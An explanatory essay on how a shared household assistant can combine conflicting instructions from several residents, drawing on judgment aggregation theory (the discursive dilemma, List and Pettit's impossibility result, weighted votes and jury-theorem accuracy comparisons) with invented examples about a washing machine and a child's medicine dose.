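# How a shared household assistant should combine instructions from people who know different amounts

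## What a shared household assistant has to combine

A shared household assistant is software, sometimes with a robot body or control over the lights, locks and heating, that takes instructions from several people in one home. When two of them ask for incompatible things, the assistant needs a rule for turning their instructions into a single action. This is a problem in social choice theory, which List's *Social Choice Theory* describes as the study of collective decision procedures. List's examples of what a group may need to combine include votes, preferences, judgments and welfare. People at home tend to convey several of these in one short sentence.

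Developers have mostly built assistants for one person at a time. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that the training data for language models normally attributes every instruction to one generic user. When several people write to the same assistant, the interface puts all their messages in that one role, with each person's name as a prefix. Such training includes no rule for resolving conflicts, and Yang and colleagues warn that a model may then follow whoever words a request most assertively. Conflicts should be fairly common, given that *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2024) reports an average of 17 connected devices per Australian home and 2.6 residents per household.

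### One conflict, three possible sources

*MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that receives two requests about a kitchen counter. One family member asks it to leave the counter alone because the caulk (the sealant along the joints) is fresh. Another, who does not know about the caulk, asks it to put the groceries there. The requests conflict because the two people know different things, and the second person would probably drop the request after learning about the caulk.

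The same two requests could conflict for other reasons. If the caulk dried last week and everyone knows it, one person may still like a bare counter while the other likes to unpack in one place. More information about the caulk won't help, because they want different things. If the first person owns the flat and the second is a weekend guest, they may be disagreeing about who gets to decide what goes on the counter, whatever either of them knows or prefers.

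The smart home literature has examples of the last two kinds. In *A Conflict Detection Framework for IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* (2020), one resident studies in the living room in the evening with the television off, another likes to watch it at the same hour, and neither is mistaken about anything. *KRATOS* (2019), a proposal for controlling access to smart devices, describes a household with a guest, a child, and two parents who own the system. The mother wants to restrict the smart lock after midnight and the guest wants to keep using it, so the outcome depends on their standing in the house.

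Engineers usually classify such cases by what happens to the device. The television case is a "functional conflict", because a set cannot be on and off at once. *KRATOS* separates "soft" conflicts, such as two overlapping thermostat settings, from "hard" ones, such as the lock. These labels help a system detect a conflict, but they don't explain why the people disagree. *Impact Conflict Detection of IoT Services in Multi-resident Smart Homes* borrows a definition of conflict as a disagreement between "attitudes, beliefs, values, or needs", which also doesn't separate differences in belief from differences in need.

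### Ana, Ben and Carla

In an invented household, Ana set up the assistant and pays for the account, Ben repairs whatever breaks, and Carla, who moved in recently, sleeps next to the laundry cupboard. One evening Ana tells the assistant to start the washing machine at eleven. Ben tells it to leave the machine off, and a little later Carla tells it the same.

All three agree that the machine should run tonight if, and only if, the cheap night rate for electricity applies and the hose is watertight, but they disagree about whether both conditions are met.

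| | Does the night rate apply? | Is the hose watertight? | Run the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |

Each of the three is a household member, meaning a person in the home whose instructions the assistant should give weight to. The technical term, from economics, is principal. Yang and colleagues distinguish principals, who have aims of their own for the assistant to serve, from people it only consults for information. A plumber on the phone would be in the second group. A home has to decide whether a child or a lodger counts as a household member before the assistant can apply any rule.

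An instruction, such as "Leave it off", is a request that the assistant do or not do something. It usually rests on a belief about the facts and a wish. A judgment is a yes or no answer to a factual question, such as Ben's view that the hose leaks. Each row of the table is consistent, meaning that all its answers could be true together given the agreed condition. Ana's row would be inconsistent if she said yes to both questions and no to running the machine.

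Competence is the probability that a person's judgment on a given kind of question is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of majority decisions, stresses that whether someone is right more often than wrong depends on the class of questions, and it uses the phrase "area of competence" for the questions a person is likely to get right. For example, Ben's competence might be 0.9 on plumbing and 0.6 on electricity prices, Ana's 0.6 on plumbing and 0.9 on prices, and Carla's 0.6 on both. A single number for how much Ben knows would not show that he is more reliable on plumbing than on prices.

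Authority is a person's recognised right to decide a matter, whatever that person knows about it. People also call experts authorities. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, whose judgment is a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives are reasons to act. Here, authority means only the practical kind, and the doctor's kind is called competence. On the common view, a practical authority's directive gives a reason to act because of who issued it, regardless of its content. Such authority can also be limited. In an example based on Joseph Raz's work, a manager's order overrides an employee's thought that another task would be more efficient, but it may not override the objection that the task is dangerous. Similarly, Ana might have the final say on the electricity bill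 but not on whether Carla gets to sleep. Whether knowing more can itself give someone a right to decide is a separate and harder question.

Recent designs for assistants with several users cover authority in detail but barely address competence. Yang and colleagues define the assistant's task as maximising a weighted sum. Each user *i* contributes *U_i*, a measure of how well an action serves that user, multiplied by *w_i*, a priority weight fixed in advance. Two hard limits apply: the assistant may not satisfy a lower-ranking user at the expense of a conflicting request from a higher-ranking one, and it may not reveal private information to people without permission to see it. *Harness-MU* (2026) also ranks users in a strict hierarchy and treats the core goals of the top-ranked people as fixed. Both designs account for what each person wants, what each may see and how high each one ranks,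 but neither accounts for the chance that a person is right. That omission may be tolerable in an office with a chief executive and an intern, because the intern's beliefs about company policy seldom affect decisions much. It matters more in a home, where the person who knows about the hose may have no rank at all.

### Why the source of the conflict matters

When people disagree about whether water will come out of the hose, the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion or on how the household makes decisions. A rule for combining their judgments can therefore give a right or wrong answer, and we can ask how often it is right.

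*Jury Theorems* applies its mathematics only to decisions that are "correctness-apt", meaning that they can be correct or incorrect. Actions can meet this condition as well as beliefs. Convicting a defendant, for example, is correct if the defendant did it. Running the washing machine is correct in only one of four possible situations, the one where the cheap rate applies and the hose holds. But this depends on Ana, Ben and Carla agreeing on what would make it the right thing to do. If Carla drops the agreed condition and simply wants a quiet night, the state of the hose no longer settles whether running the machine is correct, and there may be no fact that does.

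Political theorists have long debated the same question about elections, which *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) describes as whether people want political outcomes to be right or to be fair. On the epistemic view, some outcome is best whatever the procedure, and a good procedure tends to find it. On the procedural view, an outcome is right only because a proper procedure produced it. List and Goodin note that practically everyone on both sides recommends majority voting when there are only two options, so the disagreement hardly shows in that case.

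The case for unequal votes depends on the question. Giving Ben a bigger say clearly makes sense if the aim is a correct answer about a hose, but it is hard to see why he should have one when the question is whether Carla should have a quiet night.

The distinction between facts and wishes is not always clear. Carla's wish for quiet may rest on a belief that the spin cycle is audible through the wall, which she can test. *Jury Theorems* also covers voters who each judge a fact about themselves, such as which option serves their own interest, and they can get that wrong too. Philosophers disagree about whether preferences and values can be correct or incorrect in any deeper sense. The more pressing problem for an assistant is that "leave it off" sounds the same whether the speaker is worried about the hose or wants to sleep. An assistant that records only the instruction loses the information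 it needs to tell the two apart.

### The candidate rules

Eight rules cover most of what people have proposed or built. The table applies each to the washing machine, using the judgments and competences given above.

| Rule | What happens in the invented household |
|---|---|
| The account owner decides | Ana pays for the account and wants the machine on, so it runs. |
| The latest instruction wins | Carla spoke last, so it stays off. |
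| Any objection blocks the action | Ben's objection would be enough to keep it off. |
| Vote on the action | Two of three say no, so it stays off. |
| Vote on the reasons | Two of three believe in the night rate and two of three trust the hose, so it runs. |
| Votes weighted by competence | On the hose, Ben's "no" outweighs the "yes" of Ana and Carla together, so it stays off. |
| Division by topic | Ana settles the question of the rate and Ben that of the hose, so it stays off. |
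| Ask or hold a discussion before acting | The assistant tells all three that Ben suspects a leak, and waits. |

Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls voting on the action the conclusion-based procedure and voting on the reasons the premise-based procedure. Here, the two procedures give opposite results for the same three people with the same opinions, which theorists call a discursive dilemma. Endriss (2012), in *Judgement Aggregation*, lists both procedures alongside quota rules, which accept a proposition when at least a fixed percentage of the group accepts it. "Any objection blocks the action" is a quota rule that requires 100 percent of the group to accept the action.

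Following the latest instruction is one of many ways to resolve a conflict. In *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when two automated routines, such as "lock the door at nine" and "unlock the door if there is smoke", try to control the same device. According to their survey, most commercial systems, including Google Home, carry out every command at its scheduled time, so the later command determines a device's final state. Other systems cancel or delay the second routine, or pause the first and resume it afterwards. Zaidi and colleagues combined the possible changes to each routine into 81 pairs, of which 27 were distinct and workable. These 27 differ in whether and when a command runs, whether the change affects a whole routine or one command, and which routine takes priority.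 None of them depends on who asked for the routine or what that person knew.

Designers also use rules that ignore both knowledge and rank. In one *MAP* test scenario, a care robot settles conflicts by the alphabetical order of the residents' names. In another, housemates decide the temperature of their shared house by discussion. *Multi-user conflict resolution mechanisms for smart home environments* finds that most existing smart home methods detect and resolve conflicts without involving the users, although some conflicts need their participation.

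### What a rule has to pass

Five tests apply to all eight rules, starting with consistency. In the theory of judgment aggregation, a group's answers must cover every question and not contradict each other. Suppose the assistant records that the night rate applies and that the hose is watertight, and then leaves the machine off. The household's condition for running the machine is met, so the assistant has contradicted itself. When Ana asks in the morning why there are no clean shirts, it can't give an explanation that fits its record.

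Accuracy is the probability that the assistant's answer matches the facts. It applies only to questions with a correct answer, and it depends on how competent the people are and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Some mistakes do much more harm than others, which a count of correct answers doesn't show. Zaidi and colleagues describe a home where smoke sets off the alarm and unlocks the front door at 8:59 pm, and a minute later the nightly routine locks it again while someone is trying to get out. For the washing machine, suppose that a flood costs 2,000 euros, a needless night's delay costs 2 euros, and the cheap rate certainly applies. If *q* is the probability that the hose leaks, running the machine has an expected cost of 2,000*q* and waiting has an expected cost of 2(1 − *q*). Running it is cheaper only when *q* is below about one in a thousand. A rule that is right 95 percent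 of the time can therefore do more damage than one that is right 80 percent of the time, if its few errors cause floods, so the harm from the worst error needs a separate test.

People may also say things they do not believe. Carla, who wants quiet, could tell the assistant that the hose leaks. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, worked out which rules for combining judgments people can manipulate in this way. People may misreport their judgments even without selfish motives. *Jury Theorems* describes a nine-member jury whose members all want the correct verdict. A juror who believes the defendant is guilty reflects that her vote matters only if the other eight split four to four. That would mean four competent colleagues believe the defendant is innocent, which makes innocence more likely than she had thought, so she votes to acquit against her own first judgment.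 If everybody reasons this way, the votes no longer carry the information the jury was meant to pool. The test of a rule is therefore how much it rewards people for reporting something other than what they think.

The last test is whether the people in the home will put up with the rule. Zaidi and colleagues measured something close to this by showing owners of smart devices several outcomes of the same conflict and asking them to rate each from 1 to 5. No strategy satisfied people in every situation, and many respondents explained their ratings by citing personal values. The survey covered conflicts between routines, and respondents rated them one at a time and alone, whereas members of a household have to live with the rule together, even after it has gone against one of them.

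## Why majorities on the reasons and on the action can disagree

Three sensible people can produce the same clash as the invented household did over its washing machine whenever an action depends on two or more reasons. The clash matters more when the action could hurt someone, so suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla now take turns looking after a sick child and leave the medicine reminders to the assistant. They agree that it should remind the carer on duty to give a dose if, and only if, (P) the child has a fever and (Q) enough hours have passed since the last dose. This evening they answer as follows.

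| | P: Does the child have a fever? | Q: Have enough hours passed? | Give the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person reasons correctly from their own beliefs. Ben opposes the dose because he thinks the last one was too recent, and Carla opposes it because she thinks the child's temperature is normal. The contradiction appears only in the bottom row, where the household accepts both conditions but rejects the action that follows from them. This happens because the two majorities are made up of different people. Ana and Ben believe the child has a fever, Ana and Carla believe enough time has passed, and only Ana believes both.

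With three people and two reasons, the majorities on the reasons and on the action disagree only when one person accepts both reasons and each of the others accepts a different one. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible combinations of answers, or about 9 percent. If each person had a 70 percent chance of saying yes to each question, the figure would be about 13 percent. For large groups, List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives 25 percent if all combinations of answers are equally likely, and 12.5 percent if we know nothing about how likely each answer is. Members of one household read the same thermometer and talk to each other, so these figures don't predict how often a real home will meet the problem, but they are high enough that a designer should plan for it.

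Adding more reasons can make the disagreement worse. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They will do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so a majority accepts every condition, but all three vote against the sacrifice. If the child also had to eat before taking the medicine, Ana, Ben and Carla could split the same way. An assistant that followed the majority on each reason would then recommend a dose that all three oppose.

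### From courtrooms to other groups

Legal scholars came to the problem by studying courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) distinguished votes that collect preferences from votes that collect judgments. Three children choosing between a film and miniature golf are voting on their preferences, while three stewards deciding whether one jockey cut off another in a horse race are voting on their judgments. Kornhauser and Sager thought judges were more like the stewards.

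Their best-known example comes from *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993). Three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages, which the law requires if, and only if, there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only that the contract was valid, and the third accepts only that the defendant did what a valid contract would have forbidden. The defendant wins if the court counts verdicts, but loses if it counts votes on each point and then applies the law. Kornhauser and Sager called this conflict the doctrinal paradox, after the legal doctrine that links the points to the verdict. Scholars often date the paradox to the 1986 article, but Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, traces its first definition to a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. Poisson in 1837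 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921 had already noticed similar problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that the problem does not depend on legal doctrine and can arise in any group that makes decisions on the basis of reasons. He renamed it the discursive dilemma because a vote on the action can contradict reasons that the group accepts, while a vote on the reasons can impose an action that most members reject.

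Pettit also pointed out that the clash can arise from decisions made over time. A political party that has promised lower taxes and then higher defence spending has limited what it can consistently decide about the rest of the budget, even if a majority backed each promise. An assistant with a long memory could have the same problem. Suppose one majority in the invented household votes in May to keep the electricity bill under 80 euros a month, a different majority votes in June to run the air conditioner every night, and a third votes in July against cutting any other use. Each instruction has majority support, but the assistant may be unable to follow all three.

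Mongin explains that the move from courts to groups in general also changed the mathematics. Kornhauser and Sager compared two methods of reaching a verdict. In the later version, the group votes on every statement, including the condition that links the reasons to the action, and the problem is that the statements it accepts contradict each other. For the dose, those statements are "the child has a fever", "enough hours have passed", "give a dose if and only if both are true" and "don't give the dose". This version let researchers ask whether any method of counting votes could avoid the contradiction. Mongin objects that it also discards the distinction between the issues in a case and the case itself, which lawyers need. A household assistant also needs that distinction if it decides by a vote on the reasons, because it has to know which statements are the reasons.

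### What List and Pettit proved

A different threshold, such as two thirds, might seem to be all that the household needs. List and Pettit showed that the problem goes much deeper than the choice of threshold. They set three conditions for a rule that turns individual judgments into group judgments:

- It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's own answers are complete and consistent. They call this universal domain.
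- It treats people equally, so that the result stays the same if people swap opinions with each other. They call this anonymity.
- It treats questions equally. If the same people support two statements, the group gives both the same answer. They call this systematicity.

They also required three things of the group's answers. The group must accept each statement or its negation (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows logically from the other statements it accepts (deductive closure). They proved that no rule can meet all six requirements if the group has to judge P, Q and "P and Q". Because the household agrees on when to give the dose, "give the dose" amounts to "P and Q".

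The dose table shows why. Two people support "the child has a fever", two support "enough hours have passed", and two support "these are not both true". Since the rule treats people equally, only the number of supporters can matter. Since it also treats questions equally, statements with the same number of supporters must get the same answer, so the rule accepts all three or rejects all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that both conditions are true, because it has rejected the statement that they are not. But that implies the child has a fever, which the rule has rejected.

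This argument does not depend on majority voting. It also applies to a rule that accepts a statement with one vote, with two thirds of the votes, or with any odd number of votes. It extends to larger households with an odd number of members. If we add people in pairs, one who accepts both conditions and one who rejects both, each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so their support stays equal. Households with an even number of members are simpler, because half can accept "both are true" while the other half deny it, which takes only one disagreement in a household of two.

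Equal treatment of questions is the easiest condition to doubt. Mongin thinks it has only technical advantages, and it isn't obvious why a household should settle a question about a thermometer in the same way as a question about what to do. Later theorems therefore use a weaker condition called independence, which requires the group's answer to each question to depend only on people's answers to that question but lets the method vary between questions. *Judgment Aggregation* (Mongin, 2018) presents a result that covers the court example when the legal condition is itself put to a vote. If the method must also respect unanimous answers, the only method that meets the conditions is to copy one person's judgments.

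Mongin defends independence because, without it, whoever sets the questions could change the answer to one by adding or removing another. In the dose case, an assistant that asks about the fever and the hours, and then works out the action, will send the reminder, while one that asks only "should I send the reminder?" will not. In most homes only the assistant would decide which questions to ask, so it could determine the outcome without overruling anyone.

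### What each rule gives up

No workable rule can meet all the requirements. The table shows which one each rule fails to meet and what happens to the dose in the invented household, where Ana owns the account.

| Rule | What it gives up | Result for the dose |
|---|---|---|
| The account owner decides | Equal treatment of people | Reminder |
| Weighted vote on every question | Equal treatment of people | Contradiction, unless one person has at least half the weight |
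| Vote on the reasons | Equal treatment of questions | Reminder |
| Vote on the action | Any answer about the fever or the hours | No reminder |
| Unanimity on every question | An answer to every question | No answer to any of the three |
| Discussion, then a majority vote on every question | A guarantee for every combination of opinions | Depends on who changes their mind |

Letting the owner decide gives consistent instructions because one person's answers are consistent with each other. List and Pettit mention a milder version, in which the person in charge steps in only when the votes contradict each other, and the others can appeal. Following the latest instruction is guaranteed to be consistent only if the same person speaks last on every question. If Ana speaks last about the fever, Carla about the hours and Ben about the dose, the assistant ends up with the same contradiction as in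 the bottom row of the dose table.

Voting on the reasons avoids contradiction because the assistant never counts votes on the dose. But it requires people to agree on what the reasons are, and List and Pettit warn that "one individual's conclusion may be another's premise". The printed instructions on a medicine make it fairly clear which judgments come first. Still, Carla might conclude from the child's cheerful behaviour that no medicine is needed, and then use that conclusion, which the others would reach last, as a reason to think the thermometer is faulty.

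Requiring unanimity prevents contradictions but leaves some questions unanswered. List and Pettit report that a lower threshold also keeps the group consistent. With *k* questions, the group can accept only statements that get more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, which is more than two thirds for the three questions about the dose. If less than a third of the household objects to each of three statements, the objectors together make up less than the whole household, so at least one person accepts all three. Because that person is consistent, the three statements must be too. A home of three would still need unanimity, but a home of four would need only three votes.

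Leaving a question about a dose unanswered has the same effect as deciding against the dose, because the assistant sends no reminder either way. The household could make this explicit by counting every question without a unanimous yes as a no. In the dose case, the assistant would then record that the child has no fever, that not enough hours have passed, and that no dose should be given. These answers are complete and consistent, and the rule lets any one person stop the medicine. But a single no also outweighs any number of yeses, so the assistant records that the child has no fever when two of the three people think she does.

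Discussion is instead meant to prevent the combinations of opinions that make majorities inconsistent. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, proved that this can work without complete agreement, as long as people can be arranged in one line so that, for every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group's answers match that person's and are consistent.

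No such line exists for the answers in the dose table. Suppose Carla takes the child's temperature again and accepts that there is a fever. The three can then be lined up as Ana, Carla, Ben, and the majority says yes to both conditions and to the dose. Suppose instead that Ben persuades Carla that the last dose was too recent, while she still doubts the fever. The order is then Ana, Ben, Carla, and the majority accepts the fever but rejects the other condition and the dose. Both changes remove the contradiction, but the child gets the dose only in the first case. Which change is better depends only on whether the child has a fever and when the last dose was given.

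### Why weights alone do not remove the contradiction

If Ben is a nurse, the others may want his opinion to count for more. Log-odds weights, which grow with a person's competence, can make a vote on a single question more accurate. But the contradiction in the dose case remains unless one person holds at least half of the total weight.

Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights of Ana, Ben and Carla, all positive and adding up to 1. The assistant accepts any statement if the people who agree with it have more than half of the total weight.

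- Ana and Ben support "the child has a fever", with a weight of *a* + *b* = 1 − *c*.
- Ana and Carla support "enough hours have passed", with a weight of *a* + *c* = 1 − *b*.
- Ben and Carla support "don't give the dose", with a weight of *b* + *c* = 1 − *a*.

Each total is above one half exactly when the person left out of it has less than half of the weight. So if everyone has less than half, all three statements pass and the contradiction remains, even when one person has more weight than the others. For example, if Ana has 20 percent of the weight, Ben 45 percent and Carla 35 percent, the fever gets 65 percent, the hours get 55 percent and the refusal of the dose gets 80 percent.

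If one person has more than half the voting weight, the contradiction disappears because that person wins every vote. If someone has exactly half, one of the three questions ends in a tie. If Ana has 0.5, the tie is on whether to give the dose.

Larger households have the same problem. If the members are listed in any order and their weights are added up in turn, one person's weight takes the total past one half. That person forms one group, the people before them a second, and the people after them a third. If no one has more than half the weight, and no set of people has exactly half, then each group has less than half. The contradiction returns if one group holds Ana's opinions, another Ben's and the last Carla's. So, ties aside, a household that uses the same weights for every question can rule out contradictions only by giving one person more weight than everyone else combined.

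Mongin describes a more general theorem by Pauly and van Hees. They replaced equal treatment of people with the much weaker requirement that no one person dictates all the answers, and the impossibility remained. Weights can still be useful within a vote on the reasons. The assistant can count Ben's opinion more heavily on each condition and then work out the action. The result is consistent with any weights because there is no separate vote on the dose.

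### The case for voting on the reasons

Pettit argues for voting on the reasons because people can contest a decision only if they know the reasons for it and can challenge them. On his view, people are free only if nobody can interfere in their lives arbitrarily, and being able to contest decisions is one protection against such interference. He mainly has governments in mind, but he extends the argument to workplaces and families, where a person who can't contest a decision may have no protection except leaving.

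Suppose the assistant follows the majority on the reasons and sends the reminder. When Ben objects, it can tell him that the household accepted both that there was a fever and that enough hours had passed since the last dose. Ben can then show it the medicine chart, which puts the last dose two hours ago. If the assistant accepts the correction, it no longer has a case for the dose. Suppose instead that it follows the majority on the action and sends nothing. When Ana asks why, it can tell her that two people were against the dose, but it can't name a condition that the majority thinks has failed. In Pettit's terms, a group that decides like this is not "conversable". He compares it to someone who agrees that he should buy a car and that a Volvo is the best one for him, but doesn't buy one.

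Pettit adds that voting on the reasons makes people examine more of the issues. Someone who votes only on the action can hide a prejudice, or stop thinking after finding one decisive reason. Ben, for example, is sure that the last dose was too recent, so he can vote against another dose without checking the thermometer. If the assistant asks him about both conditions, it also gets his view of the fever.

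Even if a group can't give its reasons, its members can give theirs, as judges do when they write separate opinions. The assistant could tell Ana that Ben thinks it is too soon and Carla sees no fever, and Ana could discuss it with each of them. Pettit objects that groups outlast their members and are often too large for anyone to question each member, but neither point matters much in a home with three people. Pettit's other objection applies better here. When a group votes on the action, the result depends partly on how far the majorities for the different reasons overlap, and the overlap has nothing to do with whether the child needs medicine.

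Pettit also gives a case, taken from Kornhauser and Sager, that seems to count directly against voting on the reasons. A convicted person should get a retrial if the first court used inadmissible evidence or if the confession was forced. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore favor a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a vote on the reasons denies it. The same could happen in a household that agreed to call a doctor if the child has a stiff neck or trouble breathing. If Ben notices only the stiff neck, Carla notices only the trouble breathing, and Ana notices neither, an assistant that followed the vote on each symptom would not call.

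Pettit suggests several ways for the court to reach the sensible result. It could take the majority for a retrial as a sign that one of the other votes was wrong, treat "inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single question, or dismiss a ground only if every judge rejects it. The last suggestion suits the doctor example, since one person seeing a serious symptom would be enough. Each of these departs from a plain majority vote on each reason. The dose case needs a departure too, because if Ben is right about the hours, an assistant that followed the plain vote on the reasons would send a reminder for a dose that comes too soon, against the wishes of two of the three adults.

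### Agreeing on an action without agreeing why

Sometimes people don't need to agree on a reason. List gives the example of a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, one for scientific reasons, another for religious reasons and another for economic reasons. Each reason would be rejected by two votes to one, so a vote on the reasons would leave the habitat unprotected even though every member wants to protect it. List also gives a more general argument, inspired by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for leaving reasons out of collective decisions. People who agree on what to do may gain nothing from settling why, they may be unable to settle it, and trying to may offend some of them. For example, an atheist who is happy to protect the habitat may object to declaring it God's creation.

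People in a household often agree on what to do for different reasons. Ana may want the window open to clear a smell, Ben because he is hot, and Carla because she likes to hear the rain. An assistant that held a vote on each reason would keep the window shut, because each reason would get only one vote out of three.

Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, argue against Pettit using the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia wants the bistro and Lisa wants the rib restaurant, each because she thinks its food is better. Jane agrees with Lisa about the food but wants the bistro because it is round the corner. If the friends voted on the reasons, they would decide that quality should settle the choice and that the rib restaurant has the better food, so they would go there even though two of them want the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager find it bizarre to deny Jane her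 vote because she cares about distance. The friends are combining preferences, and each has the final say over her own.

Pettit's argument therefore applies to fewer household decisions, but it does apply to the dose. Ben could be mistaken about the last dose, and the others need a way to discover and correct his mistake. For the window or the restaurant, the assistant only needs to count what people want.

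Kornhauser and Sager didn't think either method was always better for courts. In their 1993 article, they proposed that whenever the two methods conflict, the judges discuss factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more, then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. A household could do the same, but by the time the conflict over the dose appears, Ben and Carla can see that a vote on the action would stop the dose, and they have the votes to choose that method. The metavote would then just repeat their vote on the dose. The choice would be fairer if Ana, Ben and Carla picked a method for medicines before any of them knew which side it would help.

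## Whether it is more accurate to vote on the reasons or on the action

If Ana, Ben and Carla choose a voting method for medicines in advance, voting on the reasons will usually get the dose right more often than voting on the action, but its advantage is small in a group of three and sometimes disappears. *Democracy and Argument*, which Bovens and Rabinowicz presented in 2001, provides the standard comparison. In its example, a university dean should give a lecturer tenure if, and only if, both the teaching and the research are good enough. The dean can ask the faculty about each, or ask only whether to grant tenure. The same mathematics applies to a dose that depends on a fever and on the hours since the last dose.

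### The model

Bovens and Rabinowicz start from Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about yes or no questions. It assumes that each person is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and that their errors are independent. A majority is then right more often than any single member, and it approaches certainty as the group grows. With three people, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, so its accuracy is

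*M* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.7, this gives 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

The model then adds two conditions, each of which holds with probability *q*, independently of the other. A person has the same competence *p* on both, whether the condition holds or fails, and is no more likely to be right about one if right about the other. The group has an odd number of members, who all answer honestly.

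Suppose that *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, and that the child has a fever but had the last dose too recently, so the assistant should send no reminder. A vote on the reasons gets this wrong only if the majority is right about the fever and wrong about the hours, which has a probability of 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. It is therefore right 83.1 percent of the time.

When the three people vote on the action, each wrongly supports the dose if they are right about the fever and wrong about the hours, which has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Each therefore opposes the dose with probability 0.79, and at least two of the three oppose it with probability 0.79³ + 3 × 0.79² × 0.21 = 0.886.

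If both conditions hold, a vote on the reasons gives the right answer only when a majority is right about each condition, which has a probability of 0.784² = 0.615. A vote on the action is less accurate because each person must be right about both conditions to support the dose. Each person has a 0.49 chance of being right about both, and the chance that at least two people are is 0.485. The full results for *p* = 0.7 are as follows.

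| What is true | How often | Vote on the reasons is right | Vote on the action is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, and enough hours | 25% | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Fever, but too soon | 25% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Enough hours, but no fever | 25% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| No fever, and too soon | 25% | 95.3% | 97.7% |
| All evenings | 100% | 80.7% | 80.9% |

The same calculation for other levels of competence shows the lead changing hands.

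| Competence | Vote on the reasons | Vote on the action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 73.4% |
| 0.7 | 80.7% | 80.9% |
| 0.9 | 97.2% | 96.5% |

With *q* = 0.5, the child needs a dose on only a quarter of evenings, so an assistant that never sent a reminder would be right 75 percent of the time. At a competence of 0.6, both votes are less accurate than this baseline. The vote on the action comes closer to it, mainly because it more often results in no reminder.

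### Why three people are a special case

With three voters, the two methods disagree only when the answers split as in the dose example. At *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.5, this happens on 6.6 percent of evenings, so the choice of method can't change overall accuracy by much.

When the pattern does come up, each condition has two yes votes and one no. If a condition was as likely to be true as false before the vote, it is true with probability *p* after a two-to-one vote in favor. Both conditions then hold with probability *p*², so sending the reminder is more likely to be right than wrong only if *p*² is above one half, which requires a competence above 0.707. At a competence of 0.7, the chance that the child needs the dose is 49 percent, so the two methods are almost equally accurate.

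The cut-off depends heavily on *q*. If each condition holds on only 30 percent of evenings, three people need a competence of about 0.85 for a vote on the reasons to be more accurate than a vote on the action. If each holds on 70 percent, a competence of 0.51 is enough.

Bovens and Rabinowicz attribute the pattern to people reaching the right answer by mistake, which helps the vote on the action more than the vote on the reasons. For example, someone who misses the fever and wrongly thinks enough time has passed will still be right to oppose a dose that comes too soon. This can happen only when the child should not have the dose, so it is more likely when the conditions rarely hold. It also requires mistakes, which are more common in small groups of less competent people.

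In larger groups, the weakness of the vote on the action on evenings when the child needs the dose matters more. *The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2021) gives figures for eleven people with a competence of 0.7. When both conditions hold, the vote on the reasons approves 85 percent of the time and the vote on the action only 47 percent. With *q* = 0.5, the vote on the reasons is then right on about 92 percent of all evenings, compared with 86 percent for the vote on the action.

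### Being right for the right reasons

The accuracy figures above measure only whether the group chose the right action. Bovens and Rabinowicz also ask how often a group is right for the right reasons, with no mistake about either condition. For a vote on the reasons, this requires a correct majority on each condition, which happens 61.5 percent of the time at *p* = 0.7. For a vote on the action, they require a majority of people who are each right about both conditions, which happens 48.5 percent of the time at the same *p*.

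Voting on the reasons does at least as well in this comparison. Whenever the same two people are right about both conditions, a majority is right about each. But a majority can also be right about each condition when no two people are right about both, as when only Ana and Ben are right about the fever and only Ana and Carla are right about the hours.

Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, call this comparison unfair because Bovens and Rabinowicz count it as a failure when all three people give different pairs of answers and no pair has a majority. Hartmann and Sprenger suggest a better alternative, in which the group adopts the complete set of answers with the most supporters and a fixed member breaks ties. For three people with a competence of 0.7, this rule is right about both conditions 56.5 percent of the time, so the gap shrinks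 from 13 points to 5.

They also prove that, for any competence above one half, no unbiased rule is more likely than the vote on the reasons to get every condition right. A rule is unbiased if it favors neither yes nor no on any condition, so that asking "is her temperature normal?" instead of "does she have a fever?" reverses the answer. The theorem doesn't cover rules that lean towards no, which a household may want for medicines.

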